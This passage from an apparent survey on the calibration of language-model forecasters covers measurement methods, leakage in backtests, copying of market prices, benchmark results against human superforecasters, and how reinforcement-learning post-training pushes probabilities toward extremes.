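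The choice of groups can also change a reliability diagram considerably when there are few forecasts. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew diagrams for 86 days of rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and got very different curves with nine, ten and eleven groups. They recommend letting an algorithm find the best-fitting curve that never slopes downwards, so the analyst doesn't have to choose groups. For language models, *CHAIN* (2026) applied four measures of calibration error to the same forecasts and got averages from 15.6 to 20.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. Two of the measures square the gaps before averaging, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference. An ECE is hard to interpret without knowing the number of questions and the method of grouping.

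### Intervals, a simulated forecaster and a slope

The *bootstrap* gives an interval around a score without a formula. For a 300-question test, one draws 300 questions at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. When comparing two models, drawing the same questions for both and recording the difference between their scores removes the variation due to question difficulty.

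The bootstrap works well for the Brier score and the AUC, but it does not remove the bias in the ECE. Resampling adds noise to data that are already noisy, so the resampled ECEs tend to be even higher than the original ECE.

It is better to test the ECE by simulating a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The simulation keeps the model's actual forecasts and draws each outcome at random, using the probability the model gave it. Repeating this 1,000 times shows which ECEs a calibrated model with those forecasts would get. If the real ECE exceeds 950 of the simulated ones, chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The same simulations give a range around the diagonal for each group, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call a *consistency band*. A *confidence band* is centred on the observed curve instead and shows where the true curve may lie. Both bands assume that the outcomes are independent given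 the forecasts.

A small test can't support a detailed curve, but it may support two numbers. One fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the forecasts,

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=a+b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the forecast and $q$ is the estimated chance of the event. Perfect calibration means a slope $b$ of 1 and an intercept $a$ of 0. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence and a slope above 1 underconfidence. To measure whether forecasts are too high or too low overall, one fixes the slope at 1 and fits only the intercept, which comes out negative if they are too high. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 100% have infinite log-odds, so they must first be moved to something like 0.5% and 99.5%.

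*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for coronary artery disease that had a calibration slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04 when tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. With no other fault, a slope of 0.63 would mean that events forecast at 90% happen 80% of the time and events forecast at 10% happen 20%. An intercept of −1.04 with a slope of 1 would mean that events forecast at 50% happen 26% of the time. Even with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, the calibration curve can deviate from the diagonal. For a precise curve, Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. If 17% of questions resolve "Yes", reaching 200 "Yes" outcomes takes about 1,200 questions.

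### Outcomes that leak into the forecast

Waiting for outcomes can take months, so researchers often *backtest*. They take questions that have already resolved and ask the model to forecast as if from an earlier date. The test is valid only if the model has no access to information from after that date, which can reach it through its training data or search.

Developers publish a *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which a model's training data are supposed to end, but Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on it. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when a prompt told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a meeting. The model's release date is a safer limit if the developer doesn't add newer facts to its prompt. Another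 check is to ask about things nobody could have predicted from the information the model is allowed to use. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* used this check and found signs of leakage when models predicted election winners from candidates' biographies.

Search is harder to control. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and searched Google for pages dated before each one opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Many pages had changed after their publication date. For example, a missile-test database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. In other cases, the article was old but a sidebar linked to recent news. Even a missing event could be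 a clue, as when a timeline of US–Iran relations that ran to 2025 mentioned no war.

They then had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 questions for which the search had found the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, almost the same as the 0.244 it got without any pages. The score was 0.108 with the pages that leaked major information or the answer, about five per question. The same model had judged which pages leaked, and it agreed with human judges on 76% of a sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The difference in Brier score is too large for errors in those judgments to matter much.

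Leakage makes both accuracy and calibration look better than they are. A model that has read the answer gives a forecast near 0 or 100% and is right, so the ends of the reliability diagram look excellent. Performance then usually drops sharply on questions that open after the test was built. A live test avoids leakage, and a frozen archive removes the leakage that comes from search. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built such an archive from 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, and allowed models to read only text written before the forecast date.

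### Questions chosen with hindsight

A backtest can give away answers even if no later document reaches the model. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model can infer from a 2025 grading date that the answer is "No". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another had resolved early in this way. The remedy is to use only questions that would have resolved by the time of grading whichever answer was correct.

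Questions written from old news articles have a related fault, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on such questions without giving it any news, and it got over 80% of the yes/no answers right, compared with 50% for guessing. It must have learned patterns in the questions rather than anything about the events.

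Selecting questions by outcome also distorts measured calibration. Ye and colleagues started from a pool of Polymarket questions, 83% of which had resolved "No". They kept 216, about half of them "Yes", so that a constant guess would not score well. This is reasonable for comparing the same models with and without search, but it would make a calibration test misleading. Going from 17% to 50% "Yes" multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about five. If a forecaster was calibrated on the original pool, the events it gave 30% would happen about 68% of the time in a randomly balanced sample. Ye and colleagues also kept only questions for which an automated check that had access to the outcomes had found strong evidence in the archive, and forecasters rarely know in advance that such evidence exists.

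### Many questions about one event

The formulas for sampling error assume independent outcomes. If the hundred forecasts of 80% were ten wordings of each of ten questions, the standard error would be nearly 13 points instead of 4.

Paleka and colleagues give a starker example. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin to choose between two bent coins, one that lands heads two-thirds of the time and one that does so one-third of the time, and then tosses the chosen coin many times. The honest forecast for each toss is 50%, but about 67% or 33% of the tosses will be heads, so the honest forecaster will have an ECE of about 0.17 however many tosses there are. A forecaster who always answers 67% will have an ECE near zero half the time and near 0.33 otherwise. The same can happen with real questions if many outcomes depend on who wins a US presidential election. In a comparison of dozens of models,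 the best score may then go to a model that was overconfident and happened to be right.

Bootstrapping whole events instead of single questions gives more accurate intervals, because questions that depend on the same election are then included or left out together. This doesn't help if the entire test depends on one event. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend several separate test periods, each with its own forecast date.

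### Low base rates and cancelling errors

Low probabilities score well when most questions resolve "No", as happened with Qwen2.5-7B's token-derived probabilities. One remedy is to also ask the model the opposite of every question and test both sets together. Exactly half of the outcomes are then "Yes", so consistently answering too low no longer improves the score.

Reporting scores separately for rare events and questions with near-even odds also helps. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare-event questions perfectly but answers 50% to the others has a Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare-event questions, but improves the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, gets about 0.10. The second forecaster has the better average, although someone worried about disasters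 would prefer the first.

Errors on different topics may cancel when an analyst pools them. Suppose a model gives 60% to 100 political events, of which 75 happen, and to 100 sports results, of which 45 happen. In total, 120 of the 200 happen, which matches the 60% forecast. But the forecasts are 15 points too low for politics and 15 points too high for sports. Each error is about three standard errors, so plotting the topics separately would reveal it. The analyst should choose the topics before seeing the results, since among twenty topics about one will be two standard errors off by chance. A pooled result also depends heavily on the mix of questions. When Paleka and colleagues examined an early version of ForecastBench, half of its 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflict.

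### Copying the market

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents amounts to a forecast of about 30%. If a model's input includes that price and the model repeats it, its calibration, Brier score and AUC will match the market's, and the test will measure the traders' forecasting skill rather than the model's.

ForecastBench is a live test, so outcomes can't leak into it, but models can copy market prices, because its market questions come with the price from ten days before the forecasts are due. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system, from Cassi AI,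 ranked above them on market questions. The institute cautioned that its human forecasts dated from 2024. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, pointed out that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

In *The Copier Line* in August 2026, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared the Brier scores of 527 ForecastBench entries with the market's on resolved market questions. After a correction for running 527 tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The two closest to being significantly better were Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, whose Brier scores were better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017, respectively. Each difference would be significant if tested alone, and both entries had already been singled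 out in the July dispute, but the superforecaster result is based on only 57 questions.

This comparison is slightly too strict, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which reflects ten more days of news than the price in the question set. The later price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the earlier one 0.084. Dominus also calculated the score for submitting the earlier price unchanged. On ForecastBench's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50, this "copier line" was 70.9. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored at or below it. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so copying it exactly would have improved their scores. A forecast close to the price does not prove copying, since a model may reach the same number from the same news.

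*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) found that a model that is less accurate than the market can still improve a combined forecast if its disagreements tend to correct the market's errors. Researchers can measure this by predicting outcomes from the market price alone, then adding the model's forecast and seeing how much the log score improves. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, did this for 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found an average improvement of about 0.001. Adding superforecasters' forecasts improved the score by about 0.09, but only one round had human data.

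A calibration test can hide the market price to keep the model from copying it, though a model with search may find it anyway. The test should also score the market on the same questions, using the price at the time of the forecast, because the final price includes later news and would make the comparison unfair to the model. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which tested models without search, used the last price before each model's training cutoff. Cases where the model and the market disagree are the most informative. If the market gives each event in a group a 30% chance and the model gives each a 50% chance, the share that happen will show which was closer.

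## How well forecasts have matched events

Language models without access to news tend to be overconfident about real events, especially when they give probabilities near 0% or 100%. Search usually makes their forecasts more accurate, and the best systems are now about as accurate as professional forecasters. There is much less evidence on whether those systems are calibrated.

### Models without search

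Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 yes/no questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The test, KalshiBench, was a backtest on questions that closed in October and November 2025, 40% of which resolved "Yes". The models could not search for information and answered each question once. Two of them had stated knowledge cutoffs in October 2025, so their training data may overlap with the earliest questions.

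The prompt asked for a yes/no answer and then for a number from 0 to 100 expressing confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that is 85% sure of "no" should write 15, but it could easily write 85. GPT-5.2 seems to have made this mistake throughout, giving its confidence in whichever answer it chose. It answered "yes" only 69 times, yet 299 of its 300 numbers were 50 or more. Nel scored every number as a probability of "yes", so a confident and correct "no" counted as a very bad forecast.

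| Model | "Yes" answers | Numbers of 50 or more | Published ECE | Average confidence in its answer | Answers that were right | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 32.4% |
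| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% |

For every model except Claude, the second and third columns are far apart, which makes the published ECEs doubtful. The last three columns are safer because they treat a "no" with 15 and a "no" with 85 alike, as 85% confidence in "no". By that measure all five models were still overconfident, Claude by about 5 percentage points on average and GPT-5.2 by about 15, much less than its ECE of 0.395 suggests. Overconfidence was greatest in the most confident answers. Their confidence averaged about 95%, so about 5% of them should have been wrong, but 15% to 32% were.

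Claude mostly used the scale as intended, so its reliability curve is meaningful. Seven of the 36 events that it gave less than a 10% chance (5% on average) happened, as did 14 of the 20 that it gave more than a 90% chance (95% on average). A perfectly calibrated forecaster making the same 300 forecasts would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, half of Claude's 0.120. Claude's Brier score of 0.227 was only slightly better than the 0.241 from always forecasting the base rate.

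Nel based the conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse on GPT-5.2, which ran at its highest reasoning setting and had the largest ECE. But the confusion over the scale inflated that ECE, and the study did not run GPT-5.2 with less reasoning for comparison. FutureEval, a series of live tournaments on Metaculus, provides a better-controlled test. In spring 2026, Metaculus entered eight models twice, with the same prompt but different amounts of reasoning. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the version with more reasoning scored better in all eight pairs. The tournament uses a logarithmic score, so any harm to calibration must have been smaller than the gain in discrimination. These models also had news search, which the models in KalshiBench lacked.

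### Differences by topic and the effect of news

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, compared six topics using 25 questions on each. The questions came from Polymarket, Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, and dated from January to July 2025. This was also a backtest. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question first without news, then with up to ten news excerpts published before the question was created.

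| Topic | Average accuracy of the four models, no news | Same, with news | GPT-5's Brier score, no news | Same, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

News raised accuracy in finance and sports and lowered it in entertainment and technology. Average accuracy across all six topics fell from 64% to 62%. These differences are uncertain because, with 25 questions, the standard error of one model's accuracy is up to 10 percentage points. Averaging four models removes little of that error, since they all answered the same questions. The high accuracy in geopolitics could also come from a low base rate.

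The calibration results have the same fault as KalshiBench's. GPT-4.1 got 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions right without news, but its Brier score was 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score could have been at most 0.34, because each right answer would have added at most 0.25 to the total before averaging and each of the three wrong ones at most 1. Some of its numbers must therefore have been its confidence in "No". GPT-5's scores contain no such contradiction. Its ECE averaged 0.19 across the topics without news and 0.20 with news, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also get about 0.20 with 25 questions in ten groups.

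The models' explanations show how news can mislead them. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, a model correctly answered "No", reasoning that the index was unlikely to rise that far in the few trading days left. It switched to "Yes" after reading about record highs. Another model switched to "Yes" on whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, because it took reports of a possible increase as evidence that the increase would take effect in time. The third question was when applications to an academic programme called MATS would open. The search had returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model made its forecast about that event instead.

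In a larger live test, search did help. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Each gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, with and without search. The Brier score here adds the squared errors for all three results, so equal probabilities would score 0.667. A day before kickoff, the average score was 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it, and the 95% interval for the improvement was 0.004 to 0.040. Waiting until two hours before kickoff improved the score by only another 0.002. The models did not always search when they could, and one searched for fewer than half of its forecasts.

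### Calibration with news and several runs

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave twelve models news summaries for 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. Each model answered five times, and Lu used the median or the mean of the five forecasts. This was a backtest, but Lu had collected the news for 130 questions on the day they opened. The best models scored about the same on those 130 as on the other 334 (OpenAI's o3, for example, had Brier scores of 0.138 and 0.135), which suggests that leakage through search had little effect.

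Lu reports reliability curves but no ECE. The models were typically overconfident, mainly about events to which they gave high probabilities. Events they gave less than a 10% chance happened about as often as forecast. GPT-4.1's curve stayed close to the diagonal up to about 70%, but events it gave higher probabilities happened much less often than forecast. Qwen3-32B gave probabilities near 100% to events that happened only half the time. Using five runs and a news service did not remove the overconfidence of these models, all of which date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

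The study's headline comparison with human experts is misleading because it sets the experts' median Brier score over questions, 0.0225, against o3's average, 0.1352. Lu concludes from this that the experts were far better, but a median ignores the size of the worst errors, which usually account for most of a Brier score. The experts' average was 0.157 on 157 of the questions, slightly worse than o3's average on the full set. On the questions with news from the opening day, the experts averaged 0.122 on 41 questions, and o3-pro averaged 0.131 on all 130. These last two averages are too uncertain to show a difference.

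The World Cup test is more favourable to newer models. Schröder and colleagues averaged the seven models' probabilities and found that the reliability curves broadly followed the diagonal, with no consistent bias. They used five groups of about 21 matches, so each point has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points and the test could detect only large errors. They also asked each model to rate its overall confidence in its forecast, separately from the probabilities. The most likely result occurred in 50% of matches in the lowest-rated group and 73% in the highest. The ratings, although not probabilities, therefore helped identify which matches were harder to predict.

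Results from *CHAIN*, which builds a graph of causes and their timing before forecasting, also suggest that raw forecasts leave considerable room for correction. The largest gap between forecast probability and observed frequency in any of ten groups was 39 points when a model forecast directly and 23 points with the full system. This measure is noisy because a group with few forecasts can have a large gap by chance. The weighted average of the squared gaps fell from 0.045 to 0.014, equivalent to typical gaps of 21 and 12 points.

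*AI forecasting in 2026* (Metaculus, 2026) reports that logistic recalibration of tournament forecasts from two quarters improved the Brier score on yes/no questions by 0.016. Logistic recalibration normally leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so the improvement comes from a lower calibration loss. A loss of 0.016 corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the forecast probability and how often the events happened. The bots in these tournaments had access to search, and many averaged several runs, so such systems can still be substantially miscalibrated. Recalibration can correct either overconfidence or underconfidence, so we can't tell from the size of the improvement which one the bots had.

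### Accuracy compared with the best humans

The leading systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench uses questions that a program writes from time series such as share prices, along with questions from forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, tested whether each system was as accurate as the median superforecaster. In July 2026 the one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is small enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a p-value of 0.14 is also compatible with the median superforecaster being more accurate.

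The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on newer questions. It says this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objects that some market questions resemble the dataset questions, on which models have an advantage. One asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Copying of market prices also complicates the comparison. Readers can't judge progress by comparing the published index on different dates, either. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index fell 4.7 points in four months because the institute's scale had shifted, while their underlying score stayed the same.

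FutureEval compares both sides on the same new questions. Its bot team is the median forecast of ten bots that did best on other questions, and its human team is the median of ten professional forecasters. (For numeric questions it averages the distributions.) The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. On each question the bots' head-to-head score is

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}},$$

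where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. The average score translates into a ratio of probabilities. For example, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the outcome, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
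| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons and in neither of the last two. In spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95% interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. For summer, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the difference between the teams and 0.784 for the change since spring. The bots caught up between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but the data can't show whether they have improved since.

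Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a competition open to the public. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots.

These results come from elaborate systems, and asking a chatbot a question once is likely to produce a worse forecast. Metaculus's own best entry in the spring tournament, which ran GPT-5.1 five times with a fixed prompt and a news search, finished 18th of 173 bots. The winning bot ran several kinds of research in parallel before forecasting. The choice of bots for a team also mattered, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

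### What the leaderboards leave open

A system can match the professionals' accuracy without being calibrated. Suppose two forecasters answer questions with a base rate of 33%, for which the uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.221. One has perfect calibration and a resolution of 0.071. The other has a resolution of 0.111 but a calibration loss of 0.040, so its probabilities typically differ from the observed frequencies by 20 percentage points. Both have a Brier score of 0.150, although the second knows more about the events and would badly mislead anyone who took its probabilities literally.

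The FutureEval score also combines calibration and discrimination. In spring, the professionals gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the bots did on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were close. A reliability curve would show whether those wins came from the bots' justified confidence or from the professionals' occasional overconfidence.

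The July announcement about ForecastBench gives rankings and p-values but no reliability curve or ECE. Among the tests described here, the World Cup curves cover the newest models, all released in May 2026 or earlier. Those models' calibration on football is weak evidence of their calibration on elections or wars, and even weaker evidence of how well calibrated later models are.

### Why the findings differ

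Some systems are overconfident, others give too few extreme probabilities, and the same model can do both. Lu also tried a prompt that asked for a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event after it has happened. With it, the two Claude Sonnet models gave probabilities of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. The models and the news were the same as before, so the prompt must have moved their forecasts toward 50%.

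Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a model gives 80% to every event it rates as likely. If 65% of those events happen in a hard set of questions and 95% in an easy set, the model is overconfident on the hard set and underconfident on the easy one. Search can have a similar effect because it makes some hard questions easy. A model that finds an official announcement of an event should raise its forecast close to 100%, and if it stays at 85%, it is underconfident. A model without search can be overconfident if it relies on a plausible story it has generated. News can also cause overconfidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes bots that treated open questions as resolved and gave nearly certain forecasts.

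Averaging forecasts from several runs or models tends to make them less extreme. For example, three runs of 99%, 97% and 62% average 86%. Averaging may correct overconfidence in single runs, but if the runs are already calibrated, their average may be underconfident. This may partly explain why the average of seven models looked well calibrated in the World Cup test while single answers in KalshiBench did not, though the tests also differ in models, questions and search.

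Some bot makers deliberately avoid extreme forecasts. Among the prize winners in the autumn 2025 FutureEval tournament, 38% limited their forecasts to a set range, and those who did tended to score better. The logarithmic score explains why. If events given a 99% chance really happen 99% of the time, a bot that forecasts 95% instead loses about 0.025 points per question on average. If they happen only 90% of the time, the same cap gains it about 0.124 points. Capping is therefore worthwhile even if the bot is overconfident in this way only a fifth of the time. However, a capped bot will always be underconfident about events that really are nearly certain.

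### Intervals for numbers

Many forecasts concern quantities, such as next year's inflation rate. A forecaster can state a 90% interval, say 2.5% to 4.0%, and over many questions about 90% of such intervals should contain the outcome. The share that actually do is called their *coverage*. For 90% intervals on 100 independent questions, the standard error of coverage is 3 percentage points, so coverage of 80% would be strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

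Coverage alone is easy to manipulate. A forecaster could give absurdly wide intervals on nine questions out of ten and an absurdly narrow one on the tenth. The *interval score* prevents this by adding a penalty for misses to the width. For a 90% interval from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$(u-l)+20\max(l-y,0)+20\max(y-u,0),$$

and lower is better. The factor is 2 divided by the allowed share of misses, here 2/0.1. If inflation turns out to be 4.2%, the interval from 2.5% to 4.0% scores 1.5 + 20 × 0.2, or 5.5. A wider interval from 2.0% to 4.5% contains the outcome and scores 2.5.

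A high score on numeric questions is not evidence of good coverage. The score depends on how much probability a team places near the outcome, so a team can do well by centring its forecasts better, even if its intervals are too narrow. In spring 2026 the bot team scored 3.47 points better than the professionals on FutureEval's numeric questions, but there were only 27 of these. Some bots also raised their scores without forecasting better, by placing all their probability on whole numbers in questions about counts, such as aircraft deliveries. Humans could not do this in the website's interface. Wilson reports that Metaculus changed the format of such questions to remove the advantage.

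ForecastBench has had only yes/no questions, and its operator planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026. A quantile is a value that the outcome should stay below with a given probability, so the 5% and 95% quantiles form a 90% interval. Until such results are available for a particular system, its intervals deserve some suspicion. GPT-4o's uncorrected intervals were much too narrow in the correlation task described earlier, although that task did not involve future events.

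### Rare, distant and conditional events

The tests described here reveal little about small probabilities. Grouping forecasts from 0 to 10% together can't show whether a model distinguishes a 1% risk from an 8% risk, and Claude made only 36 forecasts in that range on KalshiBench. Detecting even a threefold error with reasonable reliability would take 300 forecasts at or near 1%. If a model gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, about three should happen if the forecasts are right, and about nine if the true chance is 3%. Treating seven or more as evidence of error would detect the threefold error about 80% of the time, and would wrongly flag accurate forecasts about 3% of the time. The outcome records would also need an error rate well below 1%.

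The forecast horizons are also short. The KalshiBench questions closed within 46 days of one another, and Lu's questions resolved an average of 38 days after the forecast. Systems appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submission, so their first scores can only cover events within those 50 days. Models that are well calibrated over six weeks may not be over ten years, when slow trends and unprecedented events matter more. Backtesting can't easily measure ten-year calibration, because the training data of today's models already includes much of what happened in the past ten years.

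A conditional forecast, such as the chance of a recession if the central bank raises interest rates in March, can be scored only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, a thousand such questions will yield about 200 usable outcomes. Even if the forecasts are well calibrated on those 200, they may be a poor guide to the effects of a decision. Central banks tend to raise rates when the economy is strong, so a low frequency of recession after rate rises does not show what a rise would do in a weak economy. Testing forecasts of those effects requires experiments or other causal evidence, in addition to a record of outcomes.

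## How training changes the probabilities and their spread

A model's calibration depends on how it was trained, as well as on the prompt, the topic and the news. Learning to predict text pushes token probabilities towards observed frequencies. Later training that rewards correct answers pushes those probabilities towards 0% or 100% and makes the runs agree more often, even if the model has learned nothing new about the event. Several groups have built better-calibrated forecasters by rewarding accurate probabilities.

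### Why predicting text favours calibration

Suppose that, in a model's training text, the answer to a certain kind of question is "Yes" 70% of the time, and nothing in the questions shows which ones. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of $p$ has an average log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) of

$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p).$$

If a model gives every question the same probability and 70% of the events happen, its average log loss is 0.61 when that probability is 70%, 0.76 at 90% and 1.39 at 99%. The loss is lowest at 70%, so the model can reduce it further only by learning which events are more likely than others.

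The argument covers a single token, but a model can express one answer in many ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied whether calibration extends to the meaning of whole answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is *semantically calibrated* if, for example, answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

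Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by assuming that training finds the corrections that are easy to learn, an assumption for which they have partial theoretical support. For example, if a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, moving a little probability to the other answers would lower its log loss by about 0.023 per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction based on its confidence would lower its loss.

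A correction is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first word. This is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but much less so when it is a calculation that takes a page of working. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but gives no reason to expect it after step-by-step reasoning.

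More than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics supported this. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When they reasoned first, they became underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but well under 100% of runs gave it.

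Forecasting differs in two ways from the cases the theory covers. The theory applies to questions that resemble the training text, but text written before an event can't contain its outcome. Most forecasting systems also reason before answering. A base model's good calibration on trivia is therefore only weak evidence that its forecasts are calibrated.

### Why rewarding correct answers sharpens the probabilities

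Much post-training uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Write $p_0(y)$ for the original probability of answer $y$, $p(y)$ for the new one, and $r(y)$ for the average reward. The training then maximizes

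$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Combining the two sums gives

$$-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} .$$

Apart from a constant, this is $-\beta$ times the divergence between $p$ and a rescaled version of $p_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$. It is therefore largest when the two are equal:

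$$p(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Take a calibrated base model that gives "Yes" 70%, and suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Over many such questions "Yes" earns 0.7 on average and "No" earns 0.3. The log-odds of "Yes" become

$$\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}+\frac{0.7-0.3}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the log-odds of "Yes" rise from 0.85 to 4.85, and its probability rises from 70% to 99.2%. Counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, the standard deviation across runs falls from 0.46 to 0.09. The event is no more predictable than before, and the model has no new information about it. A stronger penalty, $\beta=1$, would raise the probability of "Yes" only to 78%, while with no penalty the best policy is always to answer "Yes".

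This is a sensible response to a reward of one point per correct guess, because always choosing the likelier answer earns the most points on average. But the model's probability of "Yes" no longer estimates the chance of the event. The model's log loss on these questions rises from 0.61 to 1.46, so further training on text would tend to undo the change.

In this idealized case, training preserves the ranking of the questions by probability. A base probability of 55% becomes 77%, and one of 90% becomes 99.996%. Someone with access to the token probabilities could in principle recover the base probabilities. Ten sampled answers would not be enough to do this, because all ten would almost certainly be "Yes" at a probability of 99.996%, and usually would be at 99.2%.

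### Calibration before and after post-training

In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models. Post-trained models were often overconfident, meaning that their sampled answers agreed with one another more often than they were right. One comparison used three models descended from Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations, both trained with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which also learned from pairs of better and worse answers, was much less well calibrated. Its additional training used direct preference optimization, a method derived from the penalized objective above.

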